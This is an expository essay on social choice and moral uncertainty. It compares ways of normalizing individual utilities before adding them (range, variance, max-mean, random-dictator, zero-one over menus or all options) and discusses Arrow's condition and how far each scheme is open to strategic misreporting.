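| One to avoid: nine 1s, one 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5 |
| One favourite: one 1, nine 0s | 1 | 0.56 | 5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5 |

The equal weights in the first column favour the person with two clusters, for the same reason that they favoured Carol over Dan. Over the 45 pairs of options, this person's utility differences add up to 25, one unit for each pair that spans the two clusters. The differences for the person with rare extremes add up to only 9, with one unit from one pair and half a unit from each of sixteen others. Normalizing by the mean absolute difference multiplies the second person's weight by 25/9, or about 2.8, which makes the two totals equal.

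The last three columns follow the same order in an example from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which draws four moral theories with the same shapes. The deviation from the median again gives two-cluster theories the least weight relative to the others. Compared with variance, the mean absolute difference somewhat favors lopsided theories over those with extremes at both ends.

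Ana and Ben are mild versions of two of these people. Ana rates two options near the top of the scale and two at the bottom, while three of Ben's five ratings lie between 4 and 6. Because of this difference, all three measures of spread lower Ana's weight, and the group chooses Ben's favourite.

The same effect appears in a voting system that Samuel Merrill proposed in 1988, in which officials convert each voter's ratings to z-scores before adding them. In Merrill's example, reprinted in Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System*, a voter rates four candidates 100, 70, 50 and 0. The z-scores are 1.24, 0.41, −0.14 and −1.51, so the best and worst candidates are 2.75 units apart. On a ballot of 100, 100, 0 and 0, they are only 2 units apart. The first ballot has more effect on a contest between the top and bottom candidates, but less on one between the second and third, where the gap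 is 0.55 units, compared with 2 on the second ballot.

### Risk aversion

In the earlier example, two people have equal marginal utilities at a poverty line z, but one has a risk aversion of 1 and the other 3. If the options are incomes of z/2, z and 2z, marginal normalization at z gives them the same weight. The more cautious person's relative weight is 0.92 under max-mean, 0.74 under range normalization, 0.70 under variance normalization and 0.62 under mean-min. This person's utility at z is much closer to their utility at 2z than at z/2, so their preferences resemble those of someone with one option to avoid, which max-mean favors and mean-min penalizes.

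These weights don't settle who has the stronger claim to an extra dollar, because that also depends on the slope of each curve. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that under the zero-one rule, the more risk-averse person has priority only up to some income. For this pair, that cutoff is 0.86z, but it falls to about 0.25z if the scale starts at z/10 instead of z/2. Near-destitution is so bad for the cautious person that avoiding it takes up almost their whole scale. At the poverty line, an extra dollar for them then counts for only 6% as much as an extra dollar for the bolder person. The rule thus heavily penalizes the cautious person for dreading destitution, even when nobody is near it.

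### When the rules agree

If one option is best for everyone, it wins under any positive weights. In practice, an option that is close to best for everyone also wins. If B were worth 9.9 to both Ana and Ben, it would beat A unless r were above 59 and beat C unless r were below 0.017, so all the rules in the example would choose it. The choice of normalization matters most when any compromise is only slightly better than the options on either side of it.

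The statistical rules also agree if people's utilities have the same pattern. If Ben's ratings were 10, 9, 4, 0 and 0 in some other order, each of the six scales would be the same for both people, so r would always be 1. All the rules except max-mean and mean-min would also agree if Ben's pattern were Ana's turned upside down.

The size of each camp can have the same effect. With sixty people like Ana and forty like Ben, the ratio of the camps' total weights is 1.5r, which lies between 0.95 and 1.63 under the six statistical rules. B wins under all six. The two versions of marginal normalization still lead to A and C.

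Some compromises lose under every rule. If B is replaced with an option F worth 6.5 to each of them, Ana prefers A to F and F to C, while Ben prefers C to F and F to A, so the Pareto principle alone doesn't exclude F. But a coin toss between A and C has an expected utility of 7 for both, so both prefer the toss to F. Whatever the weights, F's total is below the average of A's and C's, and therefore below at least one of them. Anyone who thinks the group should choose F because the result is equal is objecting to adding utilities at all, and changing the scale doesn't address that objection.

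### Ratings of real politicians

Ratings from real surveys can be used to measure how often normalization changes the winner. In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) built elections from the Politbarometer, a regular survey in which Germans rate politicians on a fixed scale. They used 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008, with a median of 1,012 respondents. Every set of three politicians in a survey became an election among the respondents who had rated all three, which produced 126,637 elections.

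Each election was scored twice. The first score for each politician was the sum of respondents' raw ratings. For the second, each respondent's ratings were rescaled before summing, so that their favourite of the three politicians got 1 and their least liked got 0. The winner differed in 4.5% of the elections, or about 5,700.

The 4.5% would be an error rate for range normalization only if a point on the survey's scale meant the same thing for every respondent, and Green-Armytage and colleagues say they don't know how far that is true. A respondent who puts all three politicians within a point of each other may hardly care who wins, or may just dislike using the ends of the scale.

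More surprisingly, the Borda count chose the raw-sum winner in 95.4% of the elections, almost exactly as often as range normalization did. It ignores how far apart each respondent placed the politicians and gives the favourite 1 point, the middle one 1/2 and the last 0. So once every respondent had the same distance between top and bottom, knowing where they placed the middle politician hardly helped to recover the raw-sum winner. The favourite of one random respondent was the raw-sum winner only 52% of the time.

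A bit of algebra suggests why rescaling a thousand people's ratings changed so little. Let dᵢ be person i's raw gap between politicians X and Y, positive if they prefer X, and let wᵢ be the weight that normalization gives them. The average weighted gap is

average of wᵢdᵢ = (average of wᵢ) × (average of dᵢ) + covariance of wᵢ and dᵢ.

If X leads on raw ratings, the average of dᵢ is positive. Normalization can put Y ahead only if the covariance is negative and large enough to outweigh the first term. This tends to happen when X's supporters spread their ratings more widely than Y's supporters, and so lose more weight. If both camps contain a similar mix of people, the covariance is small and X stays ahead unless its lead was tiny. Ana and Ben are the opposite extreme because, in a group of two, any difference in the pattern of preferences is also a difference between the camps.

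Green-Armytage and colleagues didn't test variance normalization, but with only three candidates its weights would have been close to those of range normalization. When the best option is at 1 and the worst at 0, the standard deviation of three equally weighted utilities ranges from 0.41, if the middle option is at 1/2, to 0.47, if it is at either end. Switching between the two rules therefore changes the ratio of two people's weights by at most about 15%. With five options, as for Ana and Ben, the ratio can change by a factor of up to 1.55, and with a hundred by a factor of about seven. The close agreement in three-way elections is therefore poor evidence about choices from long lists.

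## Which options should set the scale?

A person's best, worst and average utility, and the spread around the average, all depend on which options one counts. Of the main rules, only marginal normalization avoids this. Suppose somebody adds a sixth option, F, to the five that Ana and Ben were considering:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 5 | −20 |

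The group would never choose F, since both people prefer B to it. But Ben's utilities now run from −20 to 10, so his range grows from 10 to 30 while Ana's stays at 10. Range normalization then gives one of Ana's units three times the weight of one of Ben's. In Ben's units, A scores 34, B 33 and C 22, and the group switches from B to A. Ben's strong dislike of F has reduced his influence over the choice among the other options.

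Variance normalization can even react to a clerical error. If a clerk lists D twice, Ana's standard deviation barely changes, from 4.27 to 4.26, but Ben's rises from 3.22 to 3.48. The ratio r of Ana's weight to Ben's goes up from 0.76 to 0.82. As before, A wins if r is above 2, C wins if it is below 0.8, and B wins in between, so the second D moves the choice from C to B. Other changes to the list have similar effects:

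| Options counted | r, range | Winner | r, standard deviation | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 1 | B | 0.76 | C |
| A to E, and F | 3 | A | 2.50 | A |
| A to E, with D twice | 1 | B | 0.82 | B |
| A, B, C and E | 0.6 | C | 0.57 | C |
| A, B and C | 1 | B | 0.95 | B |

D, E and F are all worse than B for both people, but under either rule, A, B or C can win depending on which of those three one counts. A measure over options can correct the clerk's mistake, but it doesn't determine whether F belongs on the list.

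### Narrow and broad scales

One response is to set the scale using only the options the group can currently choose. Amartya Sen called schemes narrow if they reset the scale for each new set of available options. Broad schemes set it once, from all the options that might arise. Ted Lockhart, who brought the zero-one rule into the debate about moral uncertainty, proposed a narrow version of it.

Narrow schemes can make choices run in a circle. An appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves this with three moral theories and three options, here called X, Y and Z:

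| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory, credence 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second theory, credence 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third theory, credence 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the menu contains only X and Y, a narrow statistical scheme can use only each theory's preference between the two. It puts every theory's preferred option at, say, 1 and the other at 0. The first and third theories prefer Y, so Y wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If the menu is Y and Z, the first two theories prefer Z, which also wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If it is Z and X, the last two prefer X, which wins by 0.6 to 0.4. So the scheme recommends Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, and these recommendations form a cycle. The same happens whether the scheme uses the range, the variance or another of the statistical scales, because with two options they all reduce to a majority vote.

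Using a single scale for all three options removes the cycle. The theories have the same range and the same variance over X, Y and Z, so their weights equal their credences, and the weighted totals are 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z. Z therefore beats X even when they are the only two options available. Z wins with only 40% of the credence in its favour because the first theory puts it two units above X, while each of the others puts X one unit above Z.

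MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord regard the cycle as a reason to reject narrow schemes, though not a decisive one. They put more weight on the objection that narrow schemes can't account for a decision mattering more to one party than to another. For example, whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian but a great deal to a Kantian.

Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about where to eat tonight and which city to move to. Getting her way is worth 2 to Ann on the restaurant and 8 on the city, and getting his way is worth 6 and 4 to Bob. Narrow range normalization makes both decisions a tie, and if they toss a coin for each, both expect to gain 5. A broad scheme might divide each person's utilities by their average gap over the two decisions, which is 5 for both. Bob then picks the restaurant and gains 6, and Ann picks the city and gains 8. The broad scheme doesn't always leave both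 better off than tossing coins. With gaps of 1 and 9 for Ann and 4 and 6 for Bob, Ann would gain 9 and Bob only 4.

A broad scheme is hard to apply because placing a single option on a person's scale requires knowing roughly where it lies among everything that person might ever have to choose between. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that people will often have very little idea. They reply that they are looking for a standard of what is right to do, and that finding a usable procedure is a separate question. That is a reasonable reply in philosophy, but it is less useful to a committee that has to count votes.

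It is also unclear what "everything" covers. Andrew Sepielli suggested that it include all conceivable options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord object that on many moral views an option's value depends on what else is available, so a list of all conceivable options couldn't give each one a fixed value. They prefer to take the range or variance within each menu of options and average it over the menus a person might face, weighting each menu by the prior probability of facing it.

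If F appears on 1% of Ben's menus and his range is 10 on all the others, his average range is 10.2, and the group still chooses B. The group would choose A only if F appeared on more than half of his menus. If Ben's range is instead measured on a single list of all conceivable options, F triples it, however unlikely F is.

The weights have to be based on prior probabilities because current probabilities change with every new piece of evidence, and the weights would change too. A person might then have to choose an option knowing that, once they had chosen it, they would wish they had chosen another.

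Another difficulty is deciding how much power to assume people have. In an online discussion of using range normalization to combine one person's conflicting values, a commenter asked whether the best outcome is the best this person could realistically bring about or the best anyone could with unlimited means. Going from one person's share of the universe to all of it might multiply the range by eight billion for the value of maximizing happiness in the universe, but by only 2 or 100 for a value with steeply diminishing returns. The choice could therefore change the relative weight of the two values by a factor of at least 80 million.

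### Arrow's condition, in two parts

Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, separate two requirements within Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives:

- *Independence*, in a narrower sense: people's preferences about options that aren't on the menu don't affect the group's ranking of the options that are.
- *Menu independence*: removing options from the menu doesn't change how the group ranks the rest.

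Peitler and Schlag credit Sen with noticing in 1993 that Arrow had assumed menu independence without stating it. The two requirements together yield Arrow's condition in its usual form. Menu independence lets us shrink the menu to the two options in question, and independence then requires us to ignore everything people think about the others.

Narrow range normalization satisfies independence but not menu independence, and broad range normalization does the reverse. No rule can satisfy both if it also treats people alike, respects unanimous preferences and follows expected utility. The cycle shows the kind of trouble that arises when a group judges each pair in isolation. *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* (Kretz and Puppe, 2025) likewise finds that impossibility results like Arrow's depend crucially on how consistent choices have to be across menus.

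Arrow defended his condition with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have submitted their rankings. He thought the officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and consider only how voters ranked the others. The economist David Pearce disagrees. In *Individual and Social Welfare* (2021), he argues that a dead winner is irrelevant as a candidate but "not informationally irrelevant", because how people ranked the winner against the survivors may help to identify the best survivor.

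Pearce illustrates the value of such information with an example from Piotr Dworczak, the judgment of Solomon. Two women claim the same baby, and each would rather have it than let the other have it. Solomon adds an option nobody should choose, which is to cut the baby in half, and learns who should get the baby by seeing which woman would rather give it up. If he had to ignore how the women ranked that option, he couldn't tell which of them should get the baby.

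Pearce also uses Arrow's theorem to argue against independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pearce considers a sympathetic observer who is unsure what each option would be like for each person, has coherent beliefs about it, and updates them on learning how everyone ranks the options. The observer treats everyone symmetrically and follows the group whenever it is unanimous. Such an observer can rank the options whatever the individual rankings are, and nobody dictates the result. By Arrow's theorem, the observer must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pearce concludes that the condition discards information that any such observer needs.

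This is a strong argument against Arrow's condition, but it doesn't show how to use the extra information. An observer who learns that Ben dreads F might infer that the difference between A and C is small for him by comparison, which is the inference built into range normalization. But the observer might equally infer that Ben has strong feelings about everything.

### A thousand toys and a fatal illness

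In another of Pearce's examples, one must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x and one prefers y, so x looks better from the rankings alone. But if the four would get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure, almost anyone would choose y, even though the children's rankings are the same.

Peitler and Schlag show how the broad zero-one rule can reach this verdict from preferences alone. If x and y set the scale, each of the four healthy children gets 1 from x and 0 from y, and x wins by 4 to 1. Now suppose the scale also includes four conceivable but unavailable options, in each of which a different healthy child dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. If the last toy takes a healthy child a thousandth of the way from this worst outcome to the best, and the cure is about as good as anything for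 the sick child, then x scores 4 and y scores 4 × 0.999 + 1 = 4.996. The cure wins as long as the last toy is worth less than a quarter of the scale.

Pearce draws a more radical conclusion. Arrow's condition excludes nothing when there are only two options, so the example shows that a ranking gives too little information even without the condition. Adding conceivable options helps, but it doesn't provide all the information Pearce wants. He mentions the unlikely possibility that the sick child is so depressed that she scarcely prefers life to death. If death is still the worst option on her list, and no option is much better than the cure, the zero-one rule still counts her death as a loss of a full unit.

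### Two theorems

Peitler and Schlag weaken each of the two requirements in turn. They assume throughout that the group follows expected utility, obeys the strong Pareto principle and treats people anonymously. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that set, though the lottery can differ from person to person. In the original table, E is comparable to the other four options, because Ana finds it as good as D, and Ben finds it as good as a fair coin toss between C and D. F isn't comparable to A, B, C, D and E, because Ben finds it worse than any lottery over them.

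The first theorem keeps independence but weakens menu independence, requiring only that removing comparable options leave the ranking of the rest unchanged. The only rule that then meets all the conditions scales each individual's utilities to run from zero to one over the menu and adds them up.

The second theorem keeps menu independence but weakens independence, which now requires only that changes in people's preferences about unavailable options not affect the ranking if those options are comparable to the rest both before and after the change. The only rule that satisfies the axioms adds up people's utilities, each scaled from zero to one over all possible options. Dhillon and Mertens had derived the same rule from other axioms.

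The proof of the first theorem uses an imaginary option for each person that is best for that person and worst for everyone else. If the menu consists only of these options, swapping two people has the same effect as swapping their options, so an anonymous planner must be indifferent between the two options. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner adds up weighted utilities. On the zero-one scale, each option's total equals the weight of the person it favours, so the weights must be equal. The proof then adds the real options and removes the imaginary ones. As long as the imaginary options lie between everyone's best and worst real ones, they are comparable, and removing them changes nothing.

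For n people, the theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible options, or eight for Ana and Ben. With fewer than 2n + 1 options, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

Both results assume that comparable options don't matter. Variance normalization violates this assumption, as it did Börgers and Choo's invariance axiom. Under variance normalization, removing E from the original list raises r from 0.76 to 0.90 and changes the choice from C to B. Peitler and Schlag also show that a weaker assumption wouldn't be enough. If only redundant options have to be irrelevant, meaning those that everyone finds as good as the same lottery, rules with unequal weights are still allowed.

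One argument against full menu independence uses an example from Sen. A polite guest might leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two. Adding an apple therefore changes whether the guest prefers taking an apple to taking nothing. One could answer that taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. Even if it isn't, the example is about manners and gives no reason to rescale anybody's utilities when an option disappears.

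### Choosing between the two rules

*Ethical Concerns in Economics* (Peitler 2024) includes a later version of the paper with the same two theorems. It recommends the menu's scale for bargaining, where people want a fair share of what they can achieve together. The menu then contains only deals that everyone finds at least as good as no deal. If D is what happens when Ana and Ben fail to agree, this excludes F, and they choose B. For public policy, it recommends the scale of all possible options, because governments often face one yes-or-no decision after another and should be consistent across them.

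In one of Peitler's examples, a monopolist can charge students and adults separate prices or a single price. With separate prices, students value their purchases at 10,000 dollars more than they pay, and adults at 61,250 dollars more. With a single price, these gains are 2,500 dollars for students and 80,000 dollars for adults, so adding up dollars favours the single price.

Suppose instead that everyone's scale runs from buying nothing to getting the product at cost, which is zero here. Moving from separate prices to the single price lowers a student's utility from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises an adult's from 0.25 to 0.33. Separate prices win if students make up more than about 29% of the customers. If only the two policies set the scale, each customer counts as one vote, and separate prices win only if students are a majority. So if 40% of the customers are students, separate prices win on the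 first scale but lose on the second.

Peitler warns that a planner who may tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice, and therefore recommends keeping to these two rules. But someone still has to decide what is possible. If the law banned prices below 10 dollars, the best outcome would be worse for everyone, and the threshold would fall from 29% to 24%.

### Utilities without limits

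Some people may have no best or worst possible outcome. Suppose Ann's utility is her income, and Bob's is the square root of his. If incomes run from 0 to 100, their utility ranges are 100 and 10, so equalizing the ranges gives Bob's utilities ten times the weight of Ann's. If incomes go up to 10,000, Bob gets a hundred times the weight, and if they go up to a million, a thousand times. Choosing a very high maximum income doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio keeps growing as the maximum rises.

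Peitler and Schlag extend their theorems to infinitely many options, but only for people who have a best and a worst among all of them. A particular menu may still lack a best option. For example, if Ann can have any share of a cake short of the whole, there is always a slightly larger share she could have. Peitler and Schlag then set the utility of the whole cake to 1, even though it isn't on the menu. This handles menus that lack a best or worst option, but not utilities that grow without bound. Peitler suggests using the menu's scale when the setting has no natural bounds, which brings back the risk of cycles.

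### A random dictator as the baseline

Max-mean normalization uses the average option rather than the worst one. The forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* interprets its scale as the amount of utility that someone who didn't know their own preferences would give up to discover them, since until then they could only choose at random. Choosing at random is hard to define, though, because an option that leads to twenty further choices could count once or twenty times. The average also includes options that nobody would want.

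Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, proposed replacing the random option with a random dictator. Pick one person by lot and let that person choose. If xⱼ* is person j's favourite option, the normalized utility of option x for person i is

uᵢ(x) / (uᵢ(xᵢ*) − (uᵢ(x₁*) + … + uᵢ(xₙ*))/n).

The divisor is how much person i would gain by being the dictator for certain instead of taking part in the lottery.

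Ana's favourite is A and Ben's is C, so the lottery gives each option a chance of one half. Ana's expected utility is (10 + 4)/2 = 7, which is 3 below her best, and Ben's is (4 + 10)/2 = 7, also 3 below his. Their weights are equal and the group chooses B. Listing D twice or adding F changes nothing, because neither is anybody's favourite. The method also works when utilities have no lower bound, as long as everyone has a favourite and nobody's favourite is infinitely bad for someone else.

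An option that only one person wants can still distort the result. Suppose G is worth 11 to Ana and −20 to Ben. It becomes Ana's favourite, and the lottery now gives Ben an expected utility of −5, 15 below his best, while Ana's is only 3.5 below hers. Her units therefore get more than four times the weight of his, and the group chooses A. Ben again loses influence because he strongly dislikes an option that the group rejects.

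Armstrong pointed out another problem: the rule counts majorities twice. With sixty people like Ana and forty like Ben, the lottery picks A 60% of the time. People like Ana are then only 2.4 below their best on average, while people like Ben are 3.6 below. Each of Ana's units therefore gets 1.5 times the weight of Ben's. Her camp is also 1.5 times as large, so its combined weight is 2.25 times that of Ben's camp. That is enough for A to win, although all six statistical rules chose B for the same group.

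Using the square root of each camp's share, in both the lottery and the sum, would bring the ratio back to 1.5. But if the sixty were two groups of thirty with very slightly different tastes, the square roots for the two groups would add up to 1.41 times the square root of sixty. The camp's total weight would therefore drop abruptly when the two groups' tastes became identical.

In the comments on the proposal, one reader worried that a random dictator would never pick an option that is everybody's second choice. Armstrong replied that the lottery only sets the scale. Suppose each of n people gives 1 to a different favourite, c to a shared second choice and 0 to everything else. Everyone gets the same scale, so the second choice wins whenever c is greater than 1/n.

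Another commenter raised a problem that affects other broad schemes too. Suppose someone is torn between total utilitarianism and a view on which population size doesn't matter, and doesn't know how many lives the universe can support. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it can support a million times as many as it otherwise would. The expected stakes for total utilitarianism are then about a thousand times what they would be in the small universe, and the scheme divides the theory's utilities by those stakes. As a result, total utilitarianism has almost no influence if the universe turns out to be small, and decides nearly everything if it turns out to be large.

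Armstrong suggested setting a separate scale for each possible size of universe. He noted that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones. This is in effect narrow normalization again, applied to each state of the world instead of each menu, and it gives up the idea that more can be at stake in one case than in another.

A third commenter pointed out that people might not name their true favourites for the lottery. For example, Ana's real favourite is A, but she could name F instead. The lottery would then leave her 5.5 below her best and Ben 15 below his, so r would rise from 1 to 2.7 and the group would choose A.

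## Can people gain by misreporting what they want?

A group usually has to ask its members for their utilities, and the members may lie. Ana's true utilities for options A to E are 10, 9, 4, 0 and 0, and Ben's are 4, 6, 10, 0 and 5. If both report honestly, range normalization chooses B and variance normalization chooses C.

Suppose Ana now reports 10 for A and 0 for everything else. Under range normalization, A scores 1.4, B 0.6 and C 1.0. Under variance normalization, they score 3.74, 1.86 and 3.10. A wins both times, so Ana gains 1 unit by lying under range normalization and 6 under variance normalization.

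Normalization blocks the crudest lie, which is to multiply all of one's utilities by a large number. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, points out that if a group simply adds the utilities people declare, anyone can manipulate the total by rescaling their own. If Ana multiplied hers by a thousand, normalization would divide the thousand back out. But she can still change her utilities relative to one another, and the rule calculates her scaling factor from the utilities she reports. Under range normalization, she can lower B, A's closest rival, from 9 to 0 without changing her highest or lowest utility. This hurts B without reducing her weight.

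Ana can gain from different lies under other schemes. Under max-mean normalization, she can tell the truth about A, B and C but falsely report 10 for D and 9 for E. This raises her average, which shrinks the gap between her highest score and her average from 5.4 to 1.6 and makes A win. Under marginal normalization, she can gain by understating how much she values the common good. If a unit of it is worth 0.4 to Ben, A wins if she claims it is worth less than 0.2 to her.

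Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the random-dictator baseline, notes that any normalization that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator can be manipulated by lying. The schemes differ in which lies benefit the person telling them, and in how much that person must know to find them.

### From range voting to approval voting

Ben can lie too. Suppose he reports 10 for C and 0 for the rest, while Ana keeps to her own lie. Under range normalization, A and C then tie, and a coin toss between them is worth 7 to Ana. She does better by raising B back to 10. That makes A, B and C tie, and a random draw among them is worth 7.67 to her. Both people are now using only the two ends of the scale, and neither can gain by changing their report again.

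In a large electorate, strategic voters do the same. Let v(x) be the score a voter gives option x, u(x) the voter's true utility, and p(x, y) a measure of how likely x and y are to be nearly tied for first place. As in the earlier argument about voting power, the chance of tipping such a race is proportional to the gap between the two scores, and the benefit is the gap between the two utilities. The expected benefit of a ballot is therefore proportional to the sum, over all pairs of options, of

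p(x, y) × (v(x) − v(y)) × (u(x) − u(y)).

Each extra hundredth of a point for B changes this sum by the same amount, so the voter should give B the full 1 if raising its score helps and 0 if it hurts. When every score is 0 or 1, range voting becomes approval voting, in which voters mark the options they accept and the option with the most marks wins. If Ana thinks all pairs are equally likely to tie, she should approve A and B, the options above her average of 4.6.

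*Preference Intensity Representation* generalizes this. It calls a ballot extremal if it is neither equivalent to abstaining nor a mixture of other available ballots. Ana's honest ballot of 1, 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0 isn't extremal because it is a mixture of three approval ballots, with 10% of the weight on approving A alone, 50% on A and B, and 40% on A, B and C. Two rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, as range voting and approval voting do.

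The result does not hold for small electorates. If Ben is honest, Ana only needs to report 7 for B and 3 for C to make A win. *Overstating* likewise finds that strategic voters exaggerate in large elections but don't have to in small ones. Even in small elections, a finer set of grades hardly changes which options can win.

Approval voting can undo what relative utilitarianism was meant to achieve, which is to take account of how strongly people prefer each option. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, shows that strategic voters elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. This is the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Suppose 60% of a large electorate are like Ana and 40% like Ben. Range normalization chooses B, the compromise, if everyone reports honestly. If they report strategically, A wins because a majority prefers it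 to every other option, however strongly the minority prefers B.

There are also many elections in which someone has a reason to lie. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) simulated elections under eight voting rules and estimated how often honest voting was stable, meaning that no group of voters could do better by voting differently together. Range voting, approval voting, Borda and Coombs were the four most vulnerable rules. The least vulnerable was the Hare rule, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and ignores how strongly voters prefer one option to another. These figures measure how often lying would help a group of voters, but not how bad the result would be.

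### Dividing goods with false reports

Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, studies people who report utility functions to a relative utilitarian rule that divides a stock of goods between them. The reports may be false, but they must be increasing and concave, so the reported value of an extra amount of a good can't rise as a person gets more of it.

The outcome can be described using an imaginary market in which everyone gets the same income in tokens, nobody may ask for more of a good than exists, and prices adjust until people want to buy exactly what is available. Sobel proves that any division this market could produce under people's true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game, meaning that some set of false reports leads to it and nobody can gain by changing only their own report. Under some further conditions, these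 are the only equilibrium outcomes when people don't randomize their reports.

Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a cake, and Ann's utility is her share while Bob's is the square root of his. If both report honestly, Ann gets three quarters, because x + √(1 − x) is highest when her share x is 3/4. Suppose instead that both claim to want only half the cake, so that each reported utility rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first half and then stays at 1. The rule then gives them half each, which is also what they would buy with equal incomes. Ann can't get more by changing her report, because increasing her share beyond half lowers Bob's reported utility at a rate of 2, and no concave function that runs from 0 to 1 rises that fast past the halfway point.

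Under honest reporting, Bob lost half of an equal share because he was averse to risk. In the equilibrium he loses nothing, because what people would buy at given prices doesn't depend on their attitudes to gambles. Relative utilitarianism uses people's preferences over gambles to measure how strongly they want things, but in Sobel's equilibria that information doesn't affect the outcome.

Sobel had proved a similar result twenty years earlier, in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981), for two people and a class of bargaining rules. The class includes John Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of people's gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Rules that produce different divisions when people report honestly can thus lead to the same division when people report strategically.

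### When honesty pays

Variance normalization instead limits the spread of a voter's ballot. Moving B's score further from the average increases the spread, so the rule shrinks all the gaps between scores to compensate. Armstrong credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with showing that this makes the rule resistant to lying, in a certain sense, when people don't know what the others want.

The reasoning uses the same sum over pairs as before. If every pair is equally likely to tie, the sum is proportional to the covariance between the voter's ballot and their true utilities. The rule fixes the ballot's standard deviation, so the voter can increase the covariance only by increasing the correlation. An honest ballot already has a correlation of 1, which is the maximum.

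Ana's false report of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 correlates at only 0.63 with her true utilities, so in a large group whose wishes she didn't know, it would bring her 63% of the expected benefit of an honest report. The lie worked in the table because Ana had just one other person to outvote and knew his numbers exactly, and the honesty claim doesn't apply under either of those conditions.

Most voters are somewhere between Ana's perfect knowledge and complete ignorance. If polls suggest that A and C are the likeliest to tie, an honest ballot is no longer the best one under the ordinary variance. But one can change the scale to fit, by giving everyone the same total, over all pairs, of

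p(x, y) × (v(x) − v(y))².

By the same argument, honesty is then optimal again as long as the probabilities in the scale match the voter's beliefs, so the claim requires shared beliefs. If p(x, y) is the product of a weight for x and a weight for y, the new scale is also a variance, with those weights as the measure over options.

Quadratic voting is based on the same idea. In the version that *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) describes, each voter gets one token, and casting v votes for an option costs v² tokens. A voter who spends the whole token and keeps the votes proportional to their utilities casts

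vⱼ = uⱼ / √(u₁² + … + uₙ²)

votes for option j. If the utilities average zero, these are the variance-normalized utilities multiplied by a constant that is the same for everyone. The paper's own mechanisms lead to a more general cost, in which votes for different options can interact, as they do in the weighted scale above.

The reason for squaring is easiest to see when people buy votes with money on a yes-or-no question, as in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014). The cost of one more vote rises in proportion to the number already bought, so someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes, provided an extra vote is equally likely to be decisive for everyone. Only quadratic costs have this property, because only quadratic functions have linear derivatives. But the chance of being decisive varies a little with how many votes a person buys, so even here votes are not exactly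 proportional to values.

Groups can also lie together. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* mentions a coalition that promotes option A by reporting 2 for A and −1 for each of two other options. Suppose half of the members have true utilities of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, and the other half have 1, −1 and 0. Under variance normalization, A would lead each rival by an average of 1.84 per member if they all reported honestly. Their joint lie raises this lead to 2.12.

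### Quinn's objections

In a 2020 essay on comparing utilities, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski discussed the honesty claim and relayed two objections from the voting theorist Jameson Quinn. Quinn argues that voters in real elections are far from sharing beliefs about the outcome, and that quadratic voting then encourages strategic voting that is particularly bad compared with strategic voting under other normalizations. He also argues that a voting method should ultimately be judged by how good its outcomes are for voters rather than by how well it resists strategy.

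Demski admits to not fully understanding the reasons for the first objection, but an example suggests what they might be. Suppose Ana is one of many voters and believes that only A and C can win. Under variance normalization, her best ballot puts A at the top, C at the bottom, and B, D and E halfway between. This widens the gap between A and C from 1.40 on an honest ballot to 3.16. But it also gives B, which she likes almost as much as A, the same score as D, which she likes least. If many voters do this and their belief is wrong, a good compromise can lose and a terrible option can do well.

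Under range normalization, the same belief does less damage. Ana would still give A a 1 and C a 0, but she would normally also give B a 1 and D a 0, in case either turns out to matter. Demski thought range normalization is probably better in practice because it reduces to approval voting, which works fairly well.

The second objection, that lying makes the outcome worse for the group, is harder to apply to normalizations. Judging whether the group is worse off requires a way to add up people's gains and losses, which the normalization was supposed to provide. Demski notes this circularity too.

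Demski left open whether some version of variance normalization could keep people honest when their beliefs differ. If voters supplied their own probabilities for the scale, they could lie about those too, gaining weight by claiming that the pairs they care most about will never be close.

### Extreme preferences and threats

Even people who can't lie about their preferences may have a reason to change them. Demski points out that under range normalization, someone whose reports are always accurate could gain by coming to see every option as either wonderful or worthless. Ana would get A if she really stopped caring about everything else. Demski suggests that political outrage and black-and-white thinking may be real examples of this. People probably can't choose their preferences so deliberately, but a party or a movement can encourage its members to regard every compromise as a defeat.

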